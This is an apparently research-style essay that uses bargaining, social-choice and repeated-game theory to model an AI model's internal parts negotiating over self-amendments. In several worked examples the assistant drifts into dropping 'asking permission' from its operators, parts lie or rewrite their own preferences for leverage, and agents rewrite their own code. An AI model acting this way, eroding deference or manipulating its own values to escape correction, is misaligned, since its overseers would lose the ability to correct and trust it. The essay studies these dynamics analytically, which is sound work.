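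The result also requires the parties to keep disagreeing even after each knows what the other believes, which Critch calls a critical assumption. Two nations might disagree in this way, and Critch and Russell hoped their result would make nations more willing to share an AI system instead of racing to build separate ones. The parts of one mind have less reason to keep disagreeing, because they receive much of the same evidence. If Curiosity knows that Task forecasts better, it could adopt Task's forecasts, and the two would have nothing left to bet on.

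### How a part can lose its influence by forecasting badly

Suppose the parts do disagree, and before choosing an amendment the assistant observes something unrelated to the amendments, such as how many users log in that morning. Task had given this observation a probability of 0.6, Deference 0.5 and Curiosity 0.4. The parts score the amendments as before, but their weights become 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27, 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 and 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10.

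"No exploring" now scores 0.27 × 9 + 0.15 × 6 = 3.33, and the compromise scores 0.27 × 6 + 0.15 × 7 + 0.10 × 5 = 3.17. The assistant gives up exploring because Curiosity made a slightly worse guess about the number of users.

If the assistant kept making observations to which the parts gave these probabilities, the weights would change quickly. Rescaled to add up to 100%, they would be:

| Observations | Task | Deference | Curiosity |
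|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 30.0% | 25.0% |
| One | 51.9% | 28.8% | 19.2% |
| Ten | 89.5% | 9.6% | 0.9% |

A part can regain lost weight if it later predicts better than the others. But if it gave zero probability to something that then happens, its weight becomes zero and stays there, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero.

Here a part loses influence over the agent's values because it was wrong about the facts, even though nobody has learned anything about whether exploring is worthwhile. A moral theory, by contrast, loses credence when an argument counts against the theory itself.

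Curiosity might also reject these terms at the start. Suppose the parts gave the other possible observation that morning probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the compromise would win after it. By its own forecast, Curiosity has a 40% chance of ending up with "no exploring", so its average score is 0.6 × 5 = 3, against 5 if the assistant always adopted the compromise. Task's average rises from 6 to 7.8. Unlike the cake bet, this policy doesn't benefit every part. It maximises the weighted sum for starting weights of 45%, 30% and 25%, but Curiosity would do better to bargain for different weights. With starting weights of 35%, 35% and 30%, the assistant would choose the compromise after either observation. Critch and Russell showed how the weights must move once the parts have set them, and a part that forecasts badly has a reason to ask for a larger share beforehand.

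The shift in weights also matters for correction. If operators gave Deference 30% of the weight, its share would fall below 10% after ten observations, even though the assistant had adopted no amendment that they could have objected to.

### Parts that disagree about when

Parts can also differ in patience. Economists usually describe patience by a discount factor, the number by which a person multiplies the value of something for each period they wait for it. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) gives the example of Constantine, with a discount factor of 0.5 a day, and Patience, with 0.8. They share everything and make decisions by adding up their utilities.

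Suppose two parts discount utility by factors of 0.5 and 0.8 per day, and they choose the option with the larger sum of discounted utilities. If each can get 10 units of utility today or 15 tomorrow, they take the 10, because 10 + 10 = 20 is more than 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5. If the choice is between 10 tomorrow and 15 the day after, they plan to wait, because 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35 is more than 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13. But if they add up their utilities afresh tomorrow, they will face the first choice again and take the 10. The pair abandons its plan even though each part is consistent on its own.

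This happens because Constantine cares so little about distant events that he barely affects decisions about them. The pair's joint discount factor is 0.65 between today and tomorrow, about 0.68 for the next day and about 0.72 for the day after, and it keeps rising towards Patience's 0.8. Economists call this pattern present bias, a preference for quick rewards that fades when all the rewards are far away. Jackson and Yariv proved that any weighted sum of people's utilities produces it if at least two people with different discount factors have some weight and everyone gets the same utility from the same consumption. They suggest that one person's present bias might come from combining motives that differ in patience.

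They also looked for a better way to combine utilities than adding them up. The method had to respect unanimity, so that if everyone prefers one stream of consumption to another, the group does too. It also had to be time-consistent in their sense, which requires the group to discount like a single person with one discount factor. They proved that if the members all have different discount factors, the only method that meets both conditions is a dictatorship, in which the group copies one member's preferences.

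A small case shows why. The table gives the value of three streams, each lasting three periods, to members with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1. (The numbers follow from Jackson and Yariv's formulas.)

| Consumption in each period | Factor 0 | Factor 0.5 | Factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Suppose the group has two members, with discount factors of 0 and 1, and compromises on the average, 0.5. The first member prefers 11, 4, 16 to 10, 10, 10 because it starts with one more unit, and the second prefers it because the total is larger. But at a factor of 0.5, the loss in the middle period outweighs the gains in the other two, so the group chooses 10, 10, 10, which neither member prefers. Jackson and Yariv showed how to construct such a case for any compromise between different discount factors.

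Voting doesn't help. If all three members vote, 11, 4, 16 beats 10, 10, 10 by two votes to one. Then 12, 4, 13 beats 11, 4, 16, and 10, 10, 10 beats 12, 4, 13, each by two to one. An agent that let a majority of its parts revise its plans could cycle through these three plans forever.

### Letting the weights change with the date

In *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, Millner and Heal (2018) argue that combining different discount factors does not have to make a group inconsistent. They say that Jackson and Yariv's definition conflates properties that need not go together. An agent is time-consistent if it still prefers a plan after carrying out the first step. Its preferences are time-invariant if it ranks possible futures the same way at every date. Its preferences are stationary if, judged on a single day, delaying two options equally never reverses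 its choice between them. Any two of these properties imply the third.

Delaying both rewards by a day changed the choice Constantine and Patience made as a pair, so their joint preferences aren't stationary. They must therefore give up either time consistency or time invariance. Jackson and Yariv define time consistency to include time invariance, so they never considered giving up time invariance alone.

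Millner and Heal proved that a weighted sum stays time-consistent if each person's weight shrinks in step with their discount factor. If β is a person's discount factor and w₀ their starting weight, their weight on day t is

w(t) = w₀ × βᵗ ÷ (the same product added up over everyone)

On day 1, Constantine's share of the weight falls from 50% to 38% and Patience's rises to 62%. They compare 13 with 13.35, as they did the day before, and stick to their plan to wait. By day 10, Constantine's share is less than 1%.

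Millner and Heal show that the pair behaves exactly as if both had constant weights and each cared about their whole life, including the past, so the impatient partner is not necessarily being suppressed. Constantine cared most about the early days, and the plan gave him more of what he wanted then.

Their example of the twins Ada and Bertha makes this reading attractive. The twins inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday, and a planner gives each half. Ada is impatient and spends most of hers within ten years, while Bertha saves. A planner with time-invariant preferences who came back after those ten years would see that only the twins' ages and bank balances had changed, and would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada to even up what remains. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair to Bertha.

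They think time invariance is more realistic when the people making the decision change. If a country finds oil, every generation will decide again how much to extract, and the later ones will not have agreed to the original plan. If a divided agent's parts stay the same, they can hold one another to a plan as the twins could, but if amendments keep replacing them, the later parts are more like the country's later generations.

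The evidence so far comes from people sharing decisions, not from the parts of one mind. In Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiments, people chose streams of payments for groups whose members had different discount factors. About three quarters of the choosers showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. Millner and Heal object that the participants made only one-off choices, which test stationarity, and that a test of time consistency would have to pay out the first instalment and then ask them to choose again. They also point to a 2014 study of household spending by Adams and colleagues, which found little evidence that households have a single shared discount factor and considerable evidence that members' weights change over time in the way that time consistency requires.

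Both sides agree that a group that applies the same weights afresh every day will abandon its own plans. They disagree about whether changing weights count as consistent, and Millner and Heal seem right that they do, since the group never regrets an earlier choice. But this consistency causes a problem for the assistant. Suppose that Task discounts by a factor of 0.9 a month, Deference by 0.95 and Curiosity by 0.99. After three years, their weights have moved from 45%, 30% and 25% to about 4%, 20% and 75%. If the assistant then faced the same four options with the same scores, "no asking permission" would score 5.61 overall and the compromise 5.45. An assistant that followed its original plan would stop deferring to its operators in its third year, and it would see this as keeping to the plan.

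### Garrabrant's case against independence

The AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant also rejects fixed weights, but because they can't express fairness. In his alternative, geometric rationality, the agent ranks gambles by a weighted product of the parts' average utilities, much like the product in the Nash solution, instead of a weighted sum.

His example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if those were the only options. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would love and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. They decide to move to Atlanta if he doesn't get the job, because the chance of California already benefits Bob so much. The scores below are invented to fit the story.

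| Plan | Alice | Bob | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 6 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Boston | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 3.6 | 8.4 | 12.0 | 30.2 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 3.0 | 9.2 | 12.2 | 27.6 |

The sum favours Boston in both situations, but the product favours Boston on its own and Atlanta as the fallback. The product therefore breaks the Independence axiom, because mixing both cities with the same 80% chance of California reverses the couple's choice between them.

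The usual argument for the axiom is that anyone who breaks it can lose money for nothing. Once Bob has failed to get the job, the couple are choosing between Atlanta and Boston again, so it seems they should pay a penny to switch to Boston. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse, because they agreed on Atlanta as part of a fair plan and still take into account the California outcome that didn't happen. *On The Independence Axiom* also argues that agents can drop the axiom without becoming irrational or exploitable. It draws partly on ergodicity economics, which derives the right way to value a gamble from how an agent's wealth develops over time.

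One reader of Garrabrant's argument replied that Bob still wants to live in Boston, and that his promise only makes that option less attractive because breaking it would upset Alice. The same reader pointed out that the couple could do better with insurance, in which Bob compensates Alice for moving to Boston. Garrabrant agreed that they should maximise a sum if one could freely compensate the other at a fixed rate, but he had deliberately chosen a decision too big for that. Another reader noted that an ordinary utility function can reproduce the couple's choices if the outcomes include whether Bob got the job offer, so that "Atlanta after losing the job" counts as a different outcome from "Atlanta". This preserves the axiom, but it requires the couple to have values about what might have happened.

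Harsanyi's theorem shows more exactly how the two approaches differ. With these scores, a weighted sum chooses Atlanta in both situations if Bob has less than three sevenths of the weight, and Boston in both if he has more, so it can match the couple's choice in either situation but not in both. If the couple settled one policy for both situations in advance, that policy would be a single point on the edge of the convex shape. It would maximise some weighted sum, so they would choose the same city in both situations, apart from ties. Garrabrant's couple break the axiom because they treat the two situations as separate bargains. Jenny's theories had the same problem with small and large bargains, and neither approach explains how large a bargain should be.

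### Whether the parts can merge without trusting each other

In 2025 Richard Ngo, who had proposed the coalitional frame the year before, raised a more practical objection to merging. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible and value every slice equally. A merged agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities gives all the cake to whoever has the higher weight. If their weights are equal, every division is equally good, so the slightest advantage to serving one of them decides who gets the cake. They could toss a coin over whose goal to adopt, but the loser would then have a strong incentive to back out.

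Ngo's broader complaint is that nothing separately protects Alice's or Bob's interests after a merger. They might want the new agent to care about fairness between them, but a weighted average of their utilities can't account for that. This makes merging risky when they can't foresee every situation the agent will face.

One reader answered that Ngo hadn't taken the example's assumptions seriously. If Alice values every slice equally, she should gladly accept slightly more than twice as much cake half the time and none the other half. A merged agent with equal weights gives the cake to whoever is easier to supply, so if each is easier to supply half the time, both expect more cake than they would get by splitting it. If each extra slice is worth less to them than the last, a weighted sum will divide the cake anyway. Ngo agreed with this, but said that the approach fails once the bargaining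 is even slightly less than ideal.

His later work provides another way round the all-or-nothing result. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* defines utilities as logarithms of probabilities, so the logarithm of the combined agent's probability for an outcome is a weighted sum of the parts' utilities, β₁ log P₁(o) + β₂ log P₂(o), minus a constant. The combined agent gives each outcome a probability that rises with this sum, rather than always choosing the outcome with the highest sum, so a small part's favourite becomes less likely but remains possible.

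Another reader defended merging as efficient. If Alice and Bob agree on anything short of the edge of the convex shape, another deal would be better for both of them, and the deals on the edge are the ones that maximise a weighted sum. They would need a coin toss only where the edge is flat, and it is probably curved for agents with realistic preferences. Ngo replied that a fully consistent married couple might need one spouse to make every decision while taking the other's wishes into account. The other would reasonably refuse, because a spouse with all the power has no incentive to keep doing that. People and countries accept some inefficiency so that each side keeps some power.

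The most concrete answer to the problem of trust was a procedure one participant called secure joint construction, in which one AI system proves to another what code it runs by letting a newly built system replace it. Both systems watch the construction, so both know the replacement's code. The old system then gives the replacement all its resources and shuts down. Ngo accepted that this works for systems with explicit utility functions in their code, which they could then merge, but not for neural networks that nobody can interpret.

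Even a merger that nobody can break depends on what the parts report beforehand. Ngo argues that the only general way to learn what another agent wants is to ask, and that a weighted sum rewards lying. A small lie would change the assistant's decision. If Task said that the compromise was worth 5 to it instead of 6, the compromise's total would fall from 6.05 to 5.60, and "no exploring" would win with 5.85. Curiosity would then have a reason to exaggerate too, and the totals would soon be a poor measure of what the parts want.

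Ngo therefore suggests that the parts bargain over a decision rule that rewards honesty, such as letting one person cut the cake and the other choose a piece. Such a rule also works for dividing things that nobody had thought of when they agreed on it. It may miss some gains that a merged agent would capture, and the two approaches differ in how much importance they give to those gains.

Some readers expected advanced AI systems to solve the problem of honesty by revealing their code to each other under controlled conditions, or by inferring each other's real goals from records of their training. Ngo doubted the second method, because a system that is better at detecting lies will face others that are better at telling them. He also pointed out that, before the merger, a system could change itself so that it really does get furious if it doesn't receive enough cake, and an inspector would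 then find nothing false in its claim. For a part of a divided agent, this would mean changing its own preferences to get better terms in the bargain over the next self-modification.

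## Whether the parts keep the bargain or reopen it

Whatever agreement an agent's parts reach, one of them will eventually do better by breaking it. Three arrangements could hold that part to the agreement. The agent can rewrite itself so that no remaining part would object. The parts can expect to deal with one another again, so that a part that breaks the agreement loses something later. Or someone outside the agent can punish or undo a breach.

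### Rewriting the agent

The most thorough kind of rewrite merges the parts into one utility function. If the assistant replaces Task, Deference and Curiosity with a single weighted function, Curiosity can't reopen the deal because it no longer exists as a separate part. The assistant also has Omohundro's reason to protect the new function. A smaller rewrite could change only the rules for amendments, for example by blocking any amendment that removes exploration.

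Each part gives up its power to object before the rewrite takes effect and gets its benefits only afterwards, so it has to trust whoever writes the code. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo raises this as a problem for any coalition that needs reorganising, because the parts find it hard to trust that a redesign from the top will serve their interests. He suggests that many small, local repairs might be easier to trust, though he hasn't worked out how they would go. Small steps also limit what a part loses if it is cheated. If Curiosity gives up its say over one hour of the day in return for a guarantee about another, and the guarantee is broken, it loses an hour and the process ends, whereas it could lose everything if it gave up its say over the whole day at once.

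Rewriting also leaves untouched whatever produced the parts. Sotala's robot acquired its fear of stoves by burning its finger, and a robot that had merged all its parts could still burn its finger again. A neural network that goes on training might develop a new tendency to explore after the old one has gone, and the new tendency never agreed to anything. So a rewrite holds only as long as the agent controls its own later changes. (A shift in the weights doesn't show that it has failed, since parts with different beliefs may have agreed that the weights should follow the evidence.)

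### Expecting to deal again

Families and villages share good and bad luck without contracts. A farmer with a good harvest gives food to a neighbour with a poor one because the neighbour may have the better harvest next year. There is no "gift police" to make the farmer give, as Kocherlakota (1993) puts it in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*.

In Kocherlakota's model, two people receive a fixed total amount of food each day, and chance decides how much of it goes to whom. Each can give some to the other. The worst that can happen to someone who refuses is that all giving stops. A person therefore keeps to the arrangement as long as

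utility of today's share + expected future utility with giving ≥ utility of keeping everything today + expected future utility without giving

Suppose a coin toss each day gives all the food to one of two people, and each person's utility is the square root of their share. With a discount factor of 0.5, someone who always gets half the food has a total utility of 0.707 × 2 = 1.41. Keeping everything today and ending the sharing arrangement gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the lucky person keeps everything and the equal split fails. Kocherlakota gives this case, and the other rows below follow from his conditions.

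| Discount factor | Fixed splits that hold | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Anything from 30:70 to 70:30 | The split stays fixed |
| 0.6 | Anything from 49:51 to 51:49 | The split stays fixed and almost equal |
| 0.5 | None | Whoever is lucky that day gets 64% |
| 0.2 | None | Whoever is lucky that day gets 95% |

Kocherlakota proved that if any fixed split can sustain itself, every arrangement that is efficient among the self-sustaining ones eventually settles on a fixed split. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, someone who starts with 20% moves up to 30% the first time the food comes to them, and then stays there. He also proved that if no fixed split can sustain itself, the shares keep changing forever, and their long-run pattern doesn't depend on the starting point.

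This qualifies Ngo's claim that parts can lock in influence early. An early advantage lasts if the parts are patient and the advantage isn't so large that the other part would rather abandon the bargain. If they are impatient, the advantage disappears over time, and the parts' shares depend on which of them is stronger at the time.

### When a part gets a better offer

A part's position can also change because its outside option, what it would get by leaving the deal, improves. Thomas and Worrall (1988), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, studied a firm and a worker who can each leave at any time and trade at the going wage instead. The worker dislikes fluctuating pay. In the best contract that neither side ever wants to break, the wage stays the same when the market moves a little. When the market moves far enough that one side would leave, the wage changes by the smallest amount that keeps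 that side in.

*Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market* (Thomas and Worrall, 2007) states this as a general rule. Every situation has a lowest wage that keeps the worker and a highest wage the firm will pay. If the old wage lies between the two, it continues. Otherwise it moves to the nearer limit, and the next adjustment starts from there. If no wage would satisfy both sides, the partnership ends.

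Suppose the assistant's parts, Task and Curiosity, divide ten hours a day equally and both prefer steady shares. Without a deal they obstruct each other, and each gets only three useful hours. The assistant then gets a one-day chance to choose its own training data, at a moment when Curiosity directs its behaviour. Curiosity could use it to secure six hours a day permanently, without Task's agreement.

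To keep Curiosity in the deal, Task has to offer something worth as much as six hours a day forever. A single day of six hours isn't enough, because Curiosity compares whole futures. Task could give five hours today and slightly more than six on every later day, but both parts would find that worse than a steady six. So the split moves to 4:6. The next day the chance has gone, but the split stays at 4:6, because Task had to promise a permanent share to match the offer. If Task broke its promise and the deal collapsed, it would get three hours a day instead of four.

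| Event | Least Task will accept | Least Curiosity will accept | Split (Task : Curiosity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deal begins | 3 | 3 | 5 : 5 |
| Curiosity could get 6 a day for good | 3 | 6 | 4 : 6 |
| Curiosity's chance passes | 3 | 3 | 4 : 6 |
| Task could get 4.5 a day for good | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 : 5.5 |
| Task's chance passes | 3 | 3 | 4.5 : 5.5 |
| Task could get 5 and Curiosity 6 on the same day | 5 | 6 | The deal ends |

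Task's own offer wins back only half of the hour it lost. The split therefore depends on the order of the offers, and the parts' present strengths alone can't explain it. The table assumes that neither part expected the offers. If they had, a part might have stayed for less, hoping for a later rise.

Thomas and Worrall report considerable evidence for a simpler version, in which workers can leave but firms have to keep their promises. Pay then rises when workers get better offers and doesn't fall afterwards. No one has tested the rule on the parts of a mind, where either side could back out.

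With three or more parts, some can leave together. Bold, in *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing*, points out that economists had usually assumed that a whole group can coordinate on a deal but a breakaway subgroup can't. If subgroups can coordinate too, a member's share depends on past events and on the current fortunes of other members who might leave. In the assistant, Task would have to allow for the possibility that Deference and Curiosity leave together and make their own deal.

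All these arrangements depend on there being a next round, and there is none after Task removes Curiosity. Repeated dealing can therefore protect Curiosity's share of the day but not its existence. Patience, which helped the parts keep a fixed split, makes removal more attractive, because a patient Task cares more about the extra hours it would gain in the future.

### Threats that hurt both sides

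Task keeps to the 4:6 split because it fears a return to three hours each, but Curiosity might not carry out that threat. If Task took an extra hour one day, both parts would still do better by overlooking it than by obstructing each other. Task could expect Curiosity to see this, so the threat might not deter it.

In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) call an agreement weakly renegotiation-proof if it never reaches a point, even after a breach, at which both sides would rather switch to another stage of the same agreement. Their simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat forever. Each gets 2 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 3 and the other gets −1. An agreement to cooperate until someone cheats, and then to cheat forever, fails the test because after the first breach both players would rather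 go back to cooperating.

A different punishment passes this test. The offender has to cooperate for some rounds while the victim cheats, and then both go back to cooperating. If the offender refuses, the punishment starts again. The victim gets 3 in each of these rounds, more than the usual 2, and so has no reason to end the punishment early. One round of punishment is enough if each player values the next round at least a third as much as the present one.

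Task and Curiosity could use the same idea. If Task takes an extra hour, it has to accept a 3:7 split for the next two days, so it gains one hour and loses two. Refusing wouldn't help, because Task would still get only three hours that day and the two days would start again. Curiosity would want the punishment to go ahead, because it gets seven hours a day instead of six.

Farrell and Maskin's condition requires that the victim do at least as well during the punishment as under the original deal, and that the offender do worse however it responds. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in the original proof and repaired it under slightly stricter conditions.

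The condition also limits how unequal an agreement can be. Farrell and Maskin consider two firms that share a market and compete on price. To keep prices at the most profitable level, each firm must get nearly a third of the joint profit. A firm with a smaller share has little to lose, so its rival could punish it only with prices so low that the rival would lose too much itself. If the firms compete on quantity instead, a ninth is enough. The same limit might benefit a small part of an agent, because a larger part that needs its cooperation can't deter it from cheating if the small part's share is tiny.

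In some games no suitable punishment exists. Farrell and Maskin describe a version of stone, paper, scissors in which the winner gets 1 and a player who loses or ties gets 0. Taking turns to win would give each player 0.5 per round on average, while choosing at random gives only a third. No renegotiation-proof agreement gives more than a third, because a player who limits what the other can get can never get more than that limit. Such games are unusual. Evans and Maskin (*Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, 1989) showed that in almost every two-player game with a finite number of moves, patient players have an efficient agreement that is renegotiation-proof.

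Safronov and Strulovici (2014), in *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that the test is sometimes too strict because it ignores what happens when one side rejects a proposal. Suppose that after a breach Task and Curiosity work slowly for a time, and each gets 3.5 hours. Both would prefer to go back to 5:5, and Task could propose it. But the parts may have a rule that if one refuses such a proposal, the one who made it drops to 3.2 hours and the one who refused gets 6.8. Curiosity would then refuse, so Task would never propose it. They compare this to bribery, where a person who exposes a bribe may be rewarded and the person who offered it punished.

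This makes harsh threats more credible, but the parts have to remember who proposed what and share the same rule about it. Sotala's firefighters couldn't do that, because they stop caring as soon as their own fear dies down. Even among parts that can, an agreement may survive both breaches and rival proposals and still be wasteful, depending on how far their interests conflict (Safronov and Strulovici 2018, *Contestable Norms*).

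### An enforcer outside the agent

People usually rely on courts to enforce agreements. An AI system's operators could play a similar role, for example by checking how the assistant spends its time and restoring exploration if Task has displaced it. They could also protect Curiosity from removal, which repeated dealing can't do, because the operators would still be there to respond after Curiosity was gone.

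An enforcer must be able to see a breach and want to act on it. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation*, specialised enforcers need incentives to carry out punishments that leave them worse off. If their means of punishment are effective enough, the best arrangement is for them alone to punish each offender once, while the wider community helps keep the enforcers in line. Operators who profit from Task's work have little reason to restore exploration, and Curiosity can't appeal to a wider community to make them do so.

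An enforcer also struggles to hold parties to terms they both want to drop. If Task and Curiosity agreed to cancel a punishment, neither would report it.

### Gaps in the agreement

Bargains also reopen when something happens that they didn't cover. Economists call such contracts incomplete. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, lists the usual explanations: the parties can't foresee every event, writing them all down costs too much, and a court may be unable to check what happened. He objects to the first because economists generally assume that the parties choose their contract rationally, which requires them to foresee at least how much they stand to gain or lose, even if they can't describe the events that would cause it.

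Tirole illustrates this with a firm that hires a researcher to invent something nobody can describe in advance. Suppose the invention would be worth 100 to the firm. They can agree that the researcher will present whatever comes up, and that the firm will either pay 70 for it or go without it. The firm will pay, because it still gains 30. But if they can renegotiate, the firm will turn the invention down as worthless and then bargain for it afresh. If they split the gain equally, the researcher gets 50. Tirole shows that in this setting no contract can guarantee the researcher more than half.

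Curiosity would face the same limit if it gave up hours now in return for 70% of whatever time its future discoveries saved. When a discovery came, Task could deny that the discovery counted and offer half instead.

Parties to a contract also leave out events they could easily describe. Few contracts in 2020 had a clause about pandemics, and Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2023), in *More is Less*, know of no rush to add one since. They suggest that an extra clause can do harm in cases it doesn't cover, because it gives the parties another standard for what they deserve. A party that gets less than it feels entitled to still does what the contract requires but makes less effort, which hurts the other party.

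Suppose the 5:5 deal has a clause giving Curiosity eight hours on public holidays, when little work comes in. Then a system failure leaves the assistant with little work on an ordinary day. Curiosity points to the holiday clause and expects eight hours, while Task points to the normal rule and expects five. If Curiosity gets 6.5 hours and Task gets 3.5, each is 1.5 hours short of what it expected. If each part's resentment wastes half an hour of the other's time for every hour it feels it has lost, they waste 1.5 hours between them. Without the clause, both would have expected the normal split. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart show that in their model, if the parties already agree on what a fair division looks like, the contract with fewer clauses is always better. But this result depends on resentment, so if Task and Curiosity don't hold grudges, they have no reason to leave the clause out.

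### When the terms lose their meaning

A harder kind of gap appears when the agent's concepts change. Suppose Ngo's medieval believer settled an inner conflict by promising a tenth of their income to the salvation of their soul and keeping the rest for their family. Then they conclude that souls don't exist. The tenth could still go to the church, or to whatever now seems closest to salvation, such as relieving suffering. Or the promise could lapse and the family could have all the income. The original terms don't settle which should happen, because none of the parts that made the bargain thought of these as different options.

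Tirole's objection doesn't help here because it assumes that each party can foresee its gains and losses. The believer's religious part measured its gains in saved souls, and that measure no longer applies to anything.

Rewriting the agent doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the believer had merged both parts into a single function, with a tenth of the weight on saving their soul. Once no action can affect the soul, that term has the same value for every option and never changes a decision. The religious part keeps its weight but loses all its influence, even though nobody has broken the deal. To avoid this, the parts would need to agree in advance on who will reinterpret the deal's terms when the concepts fail, and that person or part would gain considerable power.

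### Promises to past selves

Ngo argues that self-trust gives an agent another reason to keep its old bargains, since it wants its future self to keep the new ones. Every version of the agent gains if each keeps its predecessors' promises, so he thinks keeping them could be a Schelling point, a solution that many agents would arrive at independently because it stands out. He finds some support in updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning what it now knows. He sums up the theory's main advice as "respect your past selves".

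Ngo's doubt concerns past selves that were badly mistaken. Decision theorists' standard reason for keeping a costly promise is that the other party agreed to the deal only because it correctly predicted that the promise would be kept. An agent that would break its promises would never get such deals. But Ngo points out that an agent's earlier versions are usually too simple to predict what the later ones will do, so the later version would have received the same benefits whether or not it was going to keep its word.

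The argument from self-trust still holds, because it concerns the next self. But it doesn't determine which promises to keep. An agent could keep all of them, or only those its past self would still have wanted if it had known the facts. Its future self could follow either rule, so both support some self-trust. The looser rule would free the believer from a pointless tithe, but it would also let the later self decide what the earlier one would have wanted, even though the later self gains from one of the answers. In the case of Curiosity's reserved tenth, Task would probably judge whether the deal rested on a mistake.

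Experiments suggest that people keep promises for more than strategic reasons. In *Renegotiation Behavior and Promise-keeping Norms*, Krupka, Leider and Jiang found that most people playing a trust-based game made promises and largely kept them, even when this left them worse off. The chance to renegotiate made players more trustworthy, and successful renegotiation made them more so. A rule that lets an agent reopen a bargain by consent may therefore strengthen its promises. But the players were separate people who had grown up with norms about promises, and Ngo's argument is about what an agent would do without such norms. People's attempts to keep promises to themselves, such as resolutions to give something up, are a closer comparison.

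### What favours lock-in and what favours renegotiation

A bargain is most likely to lock in when the parts are patient, their outside options change little, and any other terms would leave at least one of them worse off. It also helps if the agent controls its own later changes and can verify its own code, and if the terms use concepts that will keep their meaning, such as hours. Reopening is more likely when the parts are impatient, new opportunities keep appearing, or the only available punishments hurt whoever imposes them. Rapid learning also makes reopening more likely, because it produces events the bargain didn't cover, concepts it didn't use, and later selves that see their predecessors as badly mistaken.

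Systems that improve quickly may therefore find it hard to keep bargains through repeated dealing alone. They are also best able to rewrite themselves, so they may prefer to fix the terms in code while the parts still agree. An agent could fix some terms and leave others open. For example, the assistant might fix a rule that no part may remove another, but let the parts renegotiate the hours every day.

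That rule matters because removal is permanent. A bargain that protects Curiosity has to hold every time Task gets a chance to remove Curiosity, because Task needs to succeed only once. If the bargain has a 5% chance of failing in this way each year, Curiosity has only about a 36% chance of surviving for 20 years.

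## Majority rules, vetoes and the fate of minority parts

A rule that no part may remove another protects Curiosity only as long as the other parts can't repeal the rule. Whether they can repeal it depends on the assistant's amendment rule, which sets how many votes a change to the assistant needs. Political scientists and economists have studied such rules in committees and constitutions. One surprising finding is that a higher threshold can leave a minority worse off.

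To apply the rules to the assistant, we treat the bargaining weights as votes and each score as the value of keeping that option for good. A part votes for an amendment if it scores the new option above the present one. An amendment needs a certain share of all the votes, so an indifferent part counts against it. Every amendment that could pass eventually comes up. For now, the parts compare each amendment only with the present state and ignore what might follow it.

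| Change | Task (45%) | Deference (30%) | Curiosity (25%) | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo to compromise | 4 → 6 | 6 → 7 | 4 → 5 | 100% |
| Status quo to "no asking permission" | 4 → 8 | 6 → 0 | 4 → 7 | 70% |
| Compromise to "no asking permission" | 6 → 8 | 7 → 0 | 5 → 7 | 70% |
| "No asking permission" to "no exploring" | 8 → 9 | 0 → 6 | 7 → 0 | 75% |
| "No exploring" to compromise | 9 → 6 | 6 → 7 | 0 → 5 | 55% |

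Every other change gets 45% of the votes or less.

### Unanimity, a simple majority and two thirds

If every part must agree, the assistant moves from the status quo to the compromise and is locked in there, because any further change would leave some part worse off. All three parts prefer the compromise to where they started. They could still waive some of their vetoes by contract, as John and David did with their pizza. But unanimity protects whatever is already in place. An assistant that started with "no exploring" would be stuck there, because Task would veto every alternative.

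Under a simple majority, the assistant never settles. From the compromise, Task and Curiosity vote to stop asking permission. Task and Deference then vote to give up exploring, which restores asking permission. Deference and Curiosity vote to return to the compromise, and the cycle repeats. Each part wins two of every three votes.

Under a two-thirds rule, the assistant again goes from the compromise to "no asking permission" and then to "no exploring", since both changes have more than two thirds of the votes. But the change back has only 55%, so the assistant stops at "no exploring", with Curiosity permanently suppressed. The higher threshold doesn't prevent the damage and makes it harder to repair. Any threshold above 55% and up to 70% has the same effect. Above 70%, Task and Curiosity can't overrule Deference, so the compromise holds.

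To judge a voting threshold, a minority has to know how high it is, which coalitions can meet it, and whether undoing a change takes as large a coalition as making it.

### Parts that look further ahead

Curiosity lost everything because it voted for "no asking permission" without considering what Task and Deference would do next. A more careful Curiosity would work backwards and see that 75% would then vote to replace "no asking permission" with "no exploring". "No exploring" would last, because only 55% would vote to change it and the rule requires two-thirds. Voting for "no asking permission" is therefore worth 0 to Curiosity instead of 7, so Curiosity votes against it. Task then has only its own 45% of the vote, and the compromise holds.

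The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2012) worked out the general version of this reasoning in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*. In their model, each state of a society determines who has the power to choose the next one. In one example, an elite rules as an absolute monarchy but would prefer a constitutional monarchy, because it would encourage the middle class to invest. But a constitutional monarchy would also give the middle class enough power to introduce full democracy, which the elite likes least. If the elite cares enough about the future, it keeps the absolute monarchy, although both groups would prefer the constitutional one.

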